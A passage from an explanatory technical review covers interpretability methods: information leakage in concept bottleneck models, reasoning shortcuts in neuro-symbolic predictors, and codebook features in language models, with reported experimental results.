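*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Models had to identify an object's shape using concepts that described other properties of the scene. Two kinds of model that passed on only yes-or-no concepts were right 24.2 per cent of the time. An ordinary bottleneck model, which passed on the same concepts as graded scores, was right 99.9 per cent of the time, so nearly all of its success came from information that its labels omit.

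### Thresholds and penalties

A hard threshold would fix this, since 0.90 and 0.93 both become 1, but Havasi and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy for two reasons. The list may lack concepts that the task requires, and a model that predicts each concept separately can't represent that fur and scales exclude each other. They addressed the second problem by predicting the concepts in sequence, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account.

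Thresholds don't guarantee that the concepts' names matter, either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no features could capture a good deal about images of digits. Eight such features have 256 possible combinations, which is enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. Hard models can also be slow to benefit from corrections. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), they started far below models with a leakage penalty and caught up only after a large share of the concepts were set to their true values.

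Almudévar and colleagues keep the graded scores but penalise the extra information. During training, a small extra network predicts each unit's activation from the true concept label alone, and the loss rises with the gap between the two. For a yes-or-no concept the target is 3 or −3, so every black-winged bird should produce about the same activation in the unit for black wings. They compared the remedies on bird photographs, animal photographs and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and deliberately left out many of the available concepts each time.

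| Percentage of correct answers | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.4 | 91.6 | 72.1 |
| Bottleneck with graded scores | 77.6 | 91.1 | 73.8 |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts, predicted in sequence | 75.5 | 89.9 | 68.9 |
| Graded scores with a weak penalty | 78.3 | 90.6 | 72.4 |
| Graded scores with a strong penalty | 73.5 | 88.7 | 70.5 |

An ordinary bottleneck loses almost no accuracy, partly because it leaks. A strong penalty lowers accuracy by two to four percentage points, and its effect on leakage varies a lot. On the images of shapes, it removed all measurable leakage, and accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it removed very little. The ordinary bottleneck's graded scores eliminated 18.5 per cent of the uncertainty about the omitted concepts, and the strongly penalised model's scores still eliminated 17.6 per cent.

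Almudévar and colleagues say the lost accuracy should not count against their method, because it shows that the answers rely less on unlabelled information. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is a complete explanation, but a patient might prefer a more accurate diagnosis. The penalty is more clearly useful when concepts are corrected. With ordinary bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, whereas models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections. A penalty can also make the concept scores more accurate. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a penalty reduced task leakage by 30 per cent and roughly halved the error in the concept scores.

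### Unnamed units beside the named ones

Another approach is to accept that the list is incomplete and give the missing information its own units. Havasi and colleagues added such a side channel to hard models, and a way to leave it out when someone needs an answer that the named concepts fully explain. But when Mahinpei and colleagues left one unit free for a missing concept, it did not reliably learn that concept, and the named units still leaked.

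*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be benign if training handles it properly. It proposes adding a loss that measures how wrong the answer is when the true values replace all the named scores. This pushes the model to use those scores as a person would expect. With only 22 named concepts, a model with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3 per cent of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the extra units. It also improved more when it received corrections.

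Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of them, about as many as two independently trained models share. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0. This is good evidence that the model uses its named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that people can understand its answers, because the gap of 26 percentage points suggests that many of the correct answers depend on the 500 unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and be far less accurate.

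The case for benign leakage depends largely on what happens when a person corrects every named concept, but in practice people will correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a partial correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when the information is divided almost perfectly between named and unnamed units. For example, a model may often score "black wing" too low for one species, while an unnamed unit has learned to compensate. If a person corrects the wing score, the unnamed unit still compensates, so the model counts the same evidence twice.

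They tested this on the birds with 80 lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the model was at some stage worse than before any correction. Adding a penalty for each correction that makes the answer worse reduced this to 51.4 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. The average harm at the worst stage was small and fell by more than 90 per cent with the new penalty. However, these results are averages over many photographs, and a radiologist correcting one X-ray needs that particular correction to help.

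### Where labels come from without annotators

Labelling every training image for dozens of concepts is expensive, and much recent work avoids it. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, separates two decisions that earlier papers often treated as one. Concept semantics covers which concepts the model uses and what they mean, and concept grounding covers how the model connects each concept to patterns in its input. Human experts supply both when they label the images.

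Concept labels can now come from other models instead of human annotators. A designer asks a language model which visible features distinguish the classes, and it returns a list of phrases such as "a long neck". CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, then scores each image by how closely its vector aligns with each phrase's vector. The phrase gives the concept its meaning, but the grounding depends on what CLIP learned to associate with that phrase. If CLIP associates "outdoors" with grass, the new model may too. Knab and colleagues note that this method can replace a dependence on annotators with a dependence on another model.

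Shuffling the concept labels is a simple check for leakage. If a model's answers depend on what its concepts mean, shuffling should reduce its accuracy to chance, which is 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this check to a well-known model that needs no human labels and found strong leakage, because the model's final layer predicts the class directly from the continuous scores. A new model that represents how concepts depend on one another showed no sign of leakage.

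Some designers instead let a network find recurring patterns in the data, then ask a person or a language model to name them. This helps when nobody knows beforehand which concepts matter, but the names are post-hoc labels, even though the finished model makes its predictions through a bottleneck.

Knab and colleagues connect grounding to Harnad's problem and doubt that current models solve it, writing that the models' grounding "often amounts to labeling rather than understanding". They also point out that a score near zero is ambiguous. A low score for "outdoors" may mean that the scene is definitely indoors, that there is little evidence either way, or that the picture doesn't show enough to decide. A person who sets the score to zero can't specify which they mean.

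The field grew from 2 of the surveyed papers in 2020 to 50 in 2025. More than 80 per cent of the papers deal only with images, although designers have extended the method to text, and the language model Steerling-8B applies it at a much larger scale. Most models still use graded scores, despite the leakage. Replacing the second part with logical rules does not guarantee that the concepts have their intended meanings. Researchers have no standard test for leakage or grounding, and studies with real users are rare. These studies often test whether the concept names make sense to people, but seldom test whether people can use them to find a model's mistakes.

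## Reasoning shortcuts: correct answers from wrongly grounded symbols

Concept bottleneck models need concept labels, from people or from another model. Neuro-symbolic predictors are designed to work without them. A network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols, and fixed logical rules written by people turn the symbols into an answer. The training data usually contains only inputs and correct answers, so designers rely on the rules to give the symbols their intended meanings, but this often fails. A reasoning shortcut is a way of assigning symbols to inputs that obeys the rules and gives correct answers even though the symbols have the wrong meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a tutorial by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), reviews research on the problem.

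Designs that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning are common. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, and classed about 45 per cent as hybrids of the two. It also found that researchers evaluate these systems in very different ways, which is a problem for detecting shortcuts because the accuracy of the final answer cannot expose them.

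### From pixels to rules to answers

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network looks at a dashcam image and gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that both are absent is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets a probability of 0.92. DeepProbLog, a programming language for such systems, does the same calculation for any set of rules:

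p(answer | input) = sum of p(symbols | input) over all combinations of symbols that yield the answer.

Training adjusts the network to make the correct answer more probable. That answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the symbol combinations that lead to it, so it doesn't matter how the probability is divided among them. Suppose the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If an image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, the network can assign "red light" a probability of 1 and still get a perfect score.

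Other designs use the rules differently. The semantic loss penalises a network for combinations of symbols and answers that break the rules. Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, so that training can measure how well the network satisfies each rule. Abductive learning works backwards from the correct answer to a combination of symbols that would explain it, and trains the network on those symbols. When a network is certain of its symbols, all these designs derive the same answer from them, so changing the design does not remove the shortcuts.

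### The smallest case

Suppose the inputs are pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the rule is y = a XOR b, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will read the pair (0, 1) as (1, 0), and both give 1. It will read (0, 0) as (1, 1), and both give 0. All the network's answers are therefore correct, so no amount of answer data can reveal the swap.

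The rule in this example is correct, the answers contain no errors, and the data can include all four pairs. The network can also tell the two digits apart perfectly. In Harnad's terms, it discriminates between them but fails to identify them, a comparison the tutorial also draws. Wentworth's point that a name does not fix a meaning applies here, although rules can narrow the possible meanings. If the rule were addition, for example, the swap would fail because the network would read a pair of 0s as 1s and answer 2.

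Marconato and colleagues suggest that people overlook this problem because they are used to ordinary logic programs. Someone who writes a program to add two digits might define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, and use them that way. A network trained on sums could swap the two sets, since the order of the digits doesn't affect the sum.

### Defining and counting shortcuts

The formal definition compares the true concepts in an input, g, with the symbols the network assigns, c. A function α describes how the network turns one into the other, so a perfectly grounded network has α(g) = g. A second function, β, stands for the rules that turn symbols into answers. A shortcut is any α that the network can learn, that differs from the correct mapping, and that satisfies

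β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable mappings that satisfy this equation, minus one for the correct mapping. The count includes only deterministic mappings, which always turn the same concepts into the same symbols.

In the XOR task, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. A network that takes in the whole pair at once can map each of these pairs to itself or to the other, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The two pairs that give 1 also allow four, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 mappings that give correct answers, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network instead reads each digit separately, it can do so in only four ways: correctly, swapped, always as 0, or always as 1. The last two produce wrong answers, so the swap is the only shortcut.

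More generally, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of possible mappings by Mᴹ. In a version of the driving task with three yes-or-no concepts, the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The other seven combinations all lead to "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings always give the correct answer, and all but one are shortcuts.

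Shortcuts can exist only if at least one answer follows from several combinations of symbols and the network is flexible enough to learn a wrong mapping. With two yes-or-no concepts and the rule y = 2a + b, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so a network that always answers correctly must have the right symbols.

Gaps in the training data create more shortcuts. Suppose a network reads digits separately and learns only from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first fixes the value of 5, which determines the values of 4 and 3, and the value of 3 then determines that of 2.

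A network can also split its probability between concepts, for example equally between "red light" and "pedestrian". Bortolotti and colleagues proved that, for probabilistic designs such as DeepProbLog, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no shortcuts of this kind either, so a network that fits the answers perfectly must have correctly grounded symbols. The proof assumes unlimited data and three further conditions: each input determines its concepts unambiguously, the answer depends on the input only through those concepts, and each combination of concepts has exactly one correct answer. A blurred photograph that might show either a pedestrian or a signpost would break the first condition.

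Designers can check for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many a task allows, assuming that the network processes objects separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and includes a procedure that checks whether the rules permit any mapping besides the intended one. Checking only for swaps between two symbols can miss shortcuts in which three symbols trade places in a cycle.

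The problem gets worse if the model also learns its rules, as concept bottleneck models do. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never pairs an even first digit with an odd second one. A model could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every kind of pair in training, but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Concept labels can correct how such a model reads the digits without making it learn the right rule.

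### What goes wrong when symbols are reused

People often choose neuro-symbolic systems because they want to reuse the symbols or read them as explanations, and shortcuts can make both unreliable. Shortcuts do no harm if people only need correct answers to inputs like those in training. The car in the earlier driving example may have learned to report "red light" for pedestrians as well as for red lights. If engineers put the same network into an ambulance and add a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

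The car's explanations are also wrong, since it will give a red light as the reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian. Engineers may formally verify that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but this gives little assurance of safety if the symbol stays false when someone steps into the road.

### Answer accuracy and symbol accuracy

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, first tested whether complete data prevents shortcuts. They trained models on every combination of digits in an XOR task with three digits instead of two, and in the addition of two handwritten digits. For each design, they collected 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. All the XOR models had learned shortcuts, as had 82.9 to 100 per cent of the addition models, depending on the design. When the models had to process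 each digit separately, none learned shortcuts. Separate processing can remove every shortcut from the three-digit task because swapping 0 and 1 in all three positions reverses the answer, which it doesn't do in the two-digit task.

They then left gaps in the data by training models on the even-odd task, which uses only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 8 as 7 still gets the correct sum of 12 for 4 and 8. The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes described by 21 yes-or-no concepts, where the model must decide whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The results below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a model finds most cases of each class and raises few false alarms.

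| Task and design | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Even-odd addition, semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even-odd addition, logic tensor network | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Even-odd addition, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

All the even-odd models processed the digits separately, so separate processing doesn't make up for missing combinations. Their symbol scores are far below the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing, because the models consistently classify digits as other digits.

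The driving results are harder to interpret. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3 on the concepts, so difficult images and poor labels explain part of the low scores. But adding the labels raised DeepProbLog's symbol score by 21 points while its answer score fell by 3, which suggests it had been getting many answers from badly grounded symbols. For some actions, it had assigned the same combination of symbols to every scene. A concept bottleneck model with extra unnamed units did well on both measures, scoring 70.8 on answers and 62.1 on concepts, although the unnamed units may have supplied part of the answers.

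These experiments show that shortcuts arise easily in standard training, but most of the evidence comes from small benchmarks. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of shortcuts in real applications is hard to estimate.

### What each remedy removes

The formulas in the 2023 study can be used to compare remedies on the two-digit XOR task. The table shows how many shortcuts remain if the training data includes all four pairs.

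| Training signal | Network reads the pair together | Network reads each digit separately |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15 | 1 |
| Answers and reconstruction of the images | 3 | 1 |
| Answers and concept labels for the pair (0, 0) | 7 | 0 |
| Answers and the sum of the digits | 3 | 0 |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. If they cover every combination of concepts, only the correct mapping remains. With fewer labels, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still be wrong about the others, so labelling one pair leaves seven shortcuts in the middle column. Separate processing makes each label more useful, because a network that has learned what a 0 looks like in one pair will recognise it in every pair. In the even-odd experiment, however, labelling some of the concepts raised the symbol score only to 21.5 with the semantic loss, and hardly at all with the other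 two designs. Adding a penalty that encourages the model to use all its symbols brought the score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for the logic tensor network.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept labels do, provided that the network's vectors for different concepts form separate clusters. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. For each digit, their network averages its vectors for one labelled image and some altered copies of that image to form a prototype. It classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. Training then favours combinations of digits that satisfy the rules and whose prototypes are close to the images.

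One of their tasks was to decide whether a 4 × 4 sudoku board of handwritten digits was valid. The rules require only that digits not repeat within a row, column or block, so a valid board stays valid however the four digits are renamed. An earlier method without labelled images judged 76 per cent of the boards correctly but recognised only 32 per cent of the digits. With one labelled image per digit, the new method got 90 per cent of the boards and 99 per cent of the digits right.

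Galván-López and colleagues also tested even-odd addition on pairs of one even and one odd digit, which the models had not seen in training. The earlier method recognised 27 per cent of the digits and got 5 per cent of the sums right, while the new one reached 96 and 93 per cent. Shortcuts can therefore fail badly on new combinations. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, which also uses one labelled image per digit, averaged 85 per cent on the digits, but its results varied widely because some of the ten training runs still learned shortcuts. The proof's condition about separate clusters therefore matters in practice, and digits satisfy it more easily than street scenes do.

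**Several tasks that share symbols** work like a longer list of rules, because the symbols must give correct answers in all of them. Under the same assumptions as the counting formula, extra tasks never add shortcuts and may remove some. In the 2023 study, models trained to add three particular pairs of digits had symbol scores of about 0, and models trained to multiply them scored between 38 and 78. Training on both tasks raised the scores to at least 98. This method requires collecting a second set of answers, and a poorly chosen second task may not help.

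Suppose a network trained to add the digits in two pairs, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, must also predict whether the first digit is larger. It can still get every answer right by reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. If it must predict the product instead of the comparison, it can still exchange 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, because neither sums nor products depend on order. Marconato and colleagues are therefore not quite right that adding the product leaves only the correct reading for these pairs. Training on the sum, product and comparison together removes every shortcut.

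**Processing objects separately** greatly reduces the number of mappings a network can learn, and needs no labels. Wang and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks that process each of k objects in the same way. If k copies of one symbol always give a different answer from k copies of any other, the error rate on symbols is at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate on answers, so it goes to zero as the answer error does. Addition meets this condition, since a pair of 7s gives 14 and no other pair of identical digits does. XOR fails it because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. The proof relies on a misread digit producing a wrong answer when it appears beside another copy of itself, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the training data leaves out such pairs.

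Driving scenes don't come divided into objects, so designers need another system to find the pedestrians and traffic lights first, and its mistakes carry over into the later steps. Shortcuts also depend on how the network connects to the rules. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tied each network output to exactly one basic statement in the rules. On variants of the handwritten-digit tasks, this produced significantly fewer shortcuts than earlier methods that pass on soft probabilities.

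**Reconstruction** adds a second network that redraws the input from the symbols and a description of its style, such as the handwriting. If the first network gives a 2 and a 5 the same symbol, the second lacks the information to redraw the right digit. This provably removes every shortcut that merges different concepts, assuming the symbols carry only content and the style description carries only style. It can't remove a swap, because the second network can learn to draw a 0 from the symbol for 1 and a 1 from the symbol for 0. In the even-odd experiment, reconstruction alone left all three symbol scores at about 0. Redrawing a whole street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

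Keeping concepts apart is still useful because it lets people label them after training. If a network has only swapped 0 and 1, a person can look at a few images and switch the names. But renaming can't separate red lights from pedestrians if the network uses one symbol for both. Marconato and colleagues warn that a network is unlikely to keep all its concepts separate by chance.

### Models that report doubt about their symbols

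When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, a model can at least indicate which symbols the training data leaves undetermined. Most neuro-symbolic predictors are instead highly confident even about badly grounded symbols, partly because they usually predict each symbol independently. For the XOR pair (1, 0), a model that has learned only from answers should give a probability of 0.5 to (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1). If it instead gives each digit an independent probability of 0.5 of being a 1, it also gives 0.25 each to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which produce the wrong answer. To fit the answers, it has to assign all the probability to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Van Krieken and colleagues proved that, for most ways of applying rules, predicting symbols independently prevents a model from expressing this uncertainty.

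A method called bears gets around this by training several networks, usually five to ten, and encouraging them to find different mappings that all give correct answers. In the driving task, one network may label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but all of them must recognise green lights, so their average is uncertain about pedestrians and red lights and confident about green lights. NeSyDM, a newer method, trains a single model that fills in the symbols step by step, taking into account those already filled in. In experiments, its uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of bears.

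These methods don't correct symbols, and agreement between networks doesn't prove that a symbol is right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. But disagreement shows where human labels would be most useful. In experiments with the ensemble method bears, using its uncertainty estimates to choose which concepts people should label reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than using those of an ordinary predictor.

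## Codebooks: forcing hidden states into a finite set of codes

In a concept bottleneck or a neuro-symbolic predictor, designers choose the names before training, and training may attach them to the wrong things. A codebook has no built-in labels that could be wrong, because designers choose only how many symbols the network can use, and training determines what each one responds to. People then have to find out what each symbol stands for, if anything, and whether the network's output depends on it.

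### Replacing a state with its nearest code

Vector quantisation replaces a hidden state with the nearest vector in a learned list, called the codebook. Each vector in the codebook is a code. Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and the hidden state is (0.9, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.05 to (1, 0), 1.45 to (0, 1) and 0.29 to (0.7, 0.7), so the network passes on (1, 0). It discards the remainder, (−0.1, 0.2), so later layers can't distinguish this state from (1.1, −0.1), which has the same nearest code.

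Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu showed in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) that even a small codebook can preserve a lot. They trained one network to turn a photograph into a grid of codes from a list of 512, and another to rebuild the photograph from the codes. The codes took up about a fortieth as much space as the original photographs, and the rebuilt ones looked only slightly blurrier. Rebuilt speech recordings kept the words but changed the intonation, although nobody had specified that words mattered more.

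### Training through a choice

Training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to each internal value would raise or lower the loss. Gradients can't pass through the step that picks the nearest code. If the hidden state changes from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.91, 0.2), the code is still (1, 0), so the gradient is zero and can't be used to adjust the layers before the codebook.

The straight-through estimator gets round this by calculating gradients as if the codebook had left the hidden state unchanged. The network still passes on (1, 0). But if a higher second number in the codebook's output would reduce the loss, training raises the second number in the hidden state from 0.2. Once it passes about 0.37, (0.7, 0.7) becomes the nearest code and the output changes.

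*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who applied it to units that output only 0 or 1. The estimate is biased, meaning it is wrong on average and not just noisy. It has the right sign with a single layer of such units, but this isn't guaranteed with several layers. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) also describes the method as biased but effective.

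Because the estimator bypasses the codes, they need a training signal of their own. In the version by van den Oord and colleagues, the total loss is

reconstruction loss + d² + βd²,

where d is the distance between the hidden state and its chosen code. The d² term moves only the code towards the state, and the βd² term moves only the state towards the code. They set β to 0.25, but values from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well.

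Each training step moves only the codes the network used in that step. A code that starts far from every hidden state never becomes the nearest, so training never brings it closer. Other codes can fall out of use when the hidden states drift away from them. Researchers call these unused codes dead codes, and they can make up most of a codebook.

### Codebooks throughout a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted codebooks at every layer of trained language models to make the models easier to understand and control. They then continued training the models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Depending on the model, the codebooks went on the attention heads, the feedforward blocks (which process each position separately), or both. Most codebooks had 10,000 codes.

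Each codebook selects the k codes whose directions are most similar to the hidden state's and outputs their sum. In the earlier example, with k = 2, the codebook would select (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) and output (1.7, 0.7). Since the comparison ignores length, (9, 2) would give the same result as (0.9, 0.2).

The researchers first tried this on a task where they knew what the network had to represent. A finite-state machine moves between a finite number of states according to fixed rules. Theirs had 100 states, each written as two digits and followed by one of ten others with equal probability. A small model read sequences of these states one digit at a time and predicted the next digit. After the first digit of a state, the model needed both that digit and the previous state to predict the second, and there were 686 such combinations. Each of its feedforward blocks output only 128 numbers, too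 few to give every combination its own unit.

With k = 1, many codes in the later feedforward blocks corresponded to a single state. One responded to the 0 in state 40. When the code for a state was active, that state was present 97.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best individual unit. The codebook had therefore separated features that overlapped in the units. Tamkin and colleagues then replaced the code for one state with the code for another. Doing this in all the feedforward blocks shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to those that fitted the new state. Changing a single block had much less effect, which suggests that the model stored the state in several places.

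These codes pass both tests of a correct name, since they respond to the right state and affect the output in the right way. But the model containing them was much worse at its task, with only 63.7 per cent of its generated transitions valid, compared with 96.8 per cent for the original model. Using 128 codes at a time and a larger codebook raised this to 95.8 per cent, but each hidden state was then a sum of 128 codes. Putting codebooks only on the attention heads barely reduced performance, but the feedforward blocks could still output any vector.

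Most of the codes were unused by the end of training. The first feedforward block used 11 of its 10,000, which is reasonable for a block that only has to tell ten digits apart, and no attention head used more than 3,071. But starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, so the extra codes seem to help during training.

### What the codes cost and what they control

The researchers also trained two models on ordinary text. The larger had 410 million parameters and read Wikipedia articles, and the smaller read children's stories. Using eight codes per attention head reduced the larger model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes per head, accuracy was 48.4 per cent. Searching the codebooks also slowed the model, which generated text at about half the normal speed even with a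 fast search method.

People named each code by reading passages in which it was active. Some codes responded to months, to names beginning with B, or to years in the 2000s. On simple features like these, codes were over 30 percentage points more precise than the best individual units. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours the codes, because they chose codes that already looked interpretable and then wrote the tests to match. Many codes in the larger model had no clear interpretation. In the smaller model, a code for fighting responded to the word "the" near "quarrel" but not to "quarrel" itself, so someone who looked only at the words that activated it could easily miss its meaning.

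The researchers checked whether the names described what the codes did by switching on codes for a topic while the model wrote. Without any codes switched on this way, 7.5 per cent of the larger model's texts mentioned football. Switching on one football code in each codebook that contained any raised the figure to 47.5 per cent, and replacing all eight active codes in those codebooks raised it to 95 per cent. A passage that began "The war was fought" became an account of a video game when they used video game codes.

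This is good evidence that the codes influence the output, but a weak test of how precise their names are. A text counted as being about football if it contained any of a few words, including "player" and "league", so a code for sport in general could have passed. These models also had codebooks on only their attention heads, so their feedforward blocks could still carry information that no code recorded.

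Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes are easier to interpret than directions. A small value along a direction can mean either that the network is unsure whether a feature is present or that the feature is only faintly present, and values too small for people to notice may still carry information. A code is either active or inactive. Codes therefore seem poorly suited to graded features such as sentiment, a concern the researchers share, although a network could use different codes for different degrees.

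The number of codes active at once matters as much as their discreteness. Choosing one code from 10,000 gives 10,000 possible outputs, but choosing eight gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷, or 91 bits of information. The larger model made such a choice in each of the 16 attention heads in each of its 24 layers. The codes hold far less information than the original vectors could, but they still allow too many combinations for anyone to list.

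A network could also encode meanings in combinations of codes instead of individual codes. In a hypothetical example from the paper, codes 1 and 2 together represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars. Any single name for code 1 would then be misleading, and the combinations could carry information that the codes' names don't describe, much as leaking scores do in a concept bottleneck. The researchers think choosing codes by similarity makes such elaborate schemes difficult, but they found codes that responded to several features.

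### Codebooks fitted to a frozen model

Codebook Features names the codes of a network that had adapted to its codebooks, so the names may not apply to the original network. When the researchers froze the Wikipedia model and trained only the codebooks, its accuracy fell to 31 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when they trained the whole model. The hidden states of an ordinary model evidently don't fit neatly into a few codes. Later researchers have therefore used codebooks to describe frozen models without making them run on the codes.

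*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to four language models that classified film reviews, online comments and news articles. In the smaller models, the method takes the vector for each word at layer 8, adjusts it slightly and replaces it with one of 400 codes. A separate decoder network then uses the codes to predict the vectors at layer 12. During training, the method picks each code at random from the five nearest to the vector, favouring closer ones, to keep more codes in use. Even so, it used the 400 codes so unevenly on the film reviews that they were equivalent to about 139 codes used equally often. Tripling the codebook to 1,200 raised that figure only to 185.

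The decoder also receives the original layer 8 vectors, so the codes can mainly represent broader patterns. But this also means the decoder could predict layer 12 well even if the codes missed something important. The language model never receives the codes, so deleting them wouldn't change its behavior.

Garg and colleagues measured label purity, the share of a code's words that come from that code's most common class of text. Average purity for RoBERTa, one of the models, was 69 per cent on film reviews, where random assignment would give 50 per cent, and 35 per cent on four kinds of news, where it would give 25 per cent. The word "entertainment" was assigned to one code in a negative review and another in a positive one, so the codes reflected context as well as the word. But purity measures how well a code predicts the class of text, not whether it represents a nameable concept. A perfect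 code for "acting" would score close to 50 per cent if positive and negative reviews mentioned acting equally often.

They also tested whether the codes' directions mattered. For each text, they found the word that most affected the model's prediction and removed the direction of its code from the vector for the whole text. Removing the direction (1, 0) from (0.9, 0.2), for example, leaves (0, 0.2). They then gave the altered vector to a small classifier trained on the unaltered vectors. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the classifier's accuracy fell from 88 to 6 per cent. Removing a random direction reduced it only to 82 per cent, and removing the direction of another active code reduced it to 62 per cent on average.

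The direction clearly matters to the classifier, but the result doesn't show that the intervention removed a concept. Guessing between positive and negative would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 6 per cent means that most answers were reversed and the altered vectors still contained information about the sentiment. The effect also varied greatly. With LLaMA-2 on news, accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this method produced the lowest accuracy in five, more than any of the four alternatives.

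The codes had no written names, so Garg and colleagues showed people word clouds of the words assigned to each code. Fourteen people saw the clouds for 19 film reviews, but not the reviews themselves, and guessed whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for word clouds from an older clustering method. They could evidently recognise sentiment in the words, but the researchers didn't ask them to identify any more specific concept. In a separate test on all three datasets, language models rated how well the words explained each prediction. Garg and colleagues' method scored highest, with an average of 1.89, slightly below the 2 that stood for "fair".

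In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted about 400 codes to the last layer of similar frozen models. Their decoder has to rebuild each hidden state from its code alone, so the code must carry more information. When a code goes unused for too long, training moves it to one of the hidden states that the current codes fit worst. The method's main benefit is that it can handle more text. With 500,000 word vectors, it needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while k-means, a standard clustering method, needed 17.5 but was slightly faster.

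People again interpret the codes from word clouds. One contained "Everton", "Arsenal" and "Chelsea", and another contained the names of baseball players. To test whether such codes mattered, Yu and colleagues removed a code's direction from the vector a model used for its decision and measured the change in the model's confidence. For RoBERTa on news, the average change was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.72 with k-means. For LLaMA-2 it was only 0.03, against 0.01 with k-means. These models depend on some of these directions to varying degrees, but they don't themselves select codes. The researchers tested only classification, so it isn't clear how well the codes would describe a model that is writing or reasoning.

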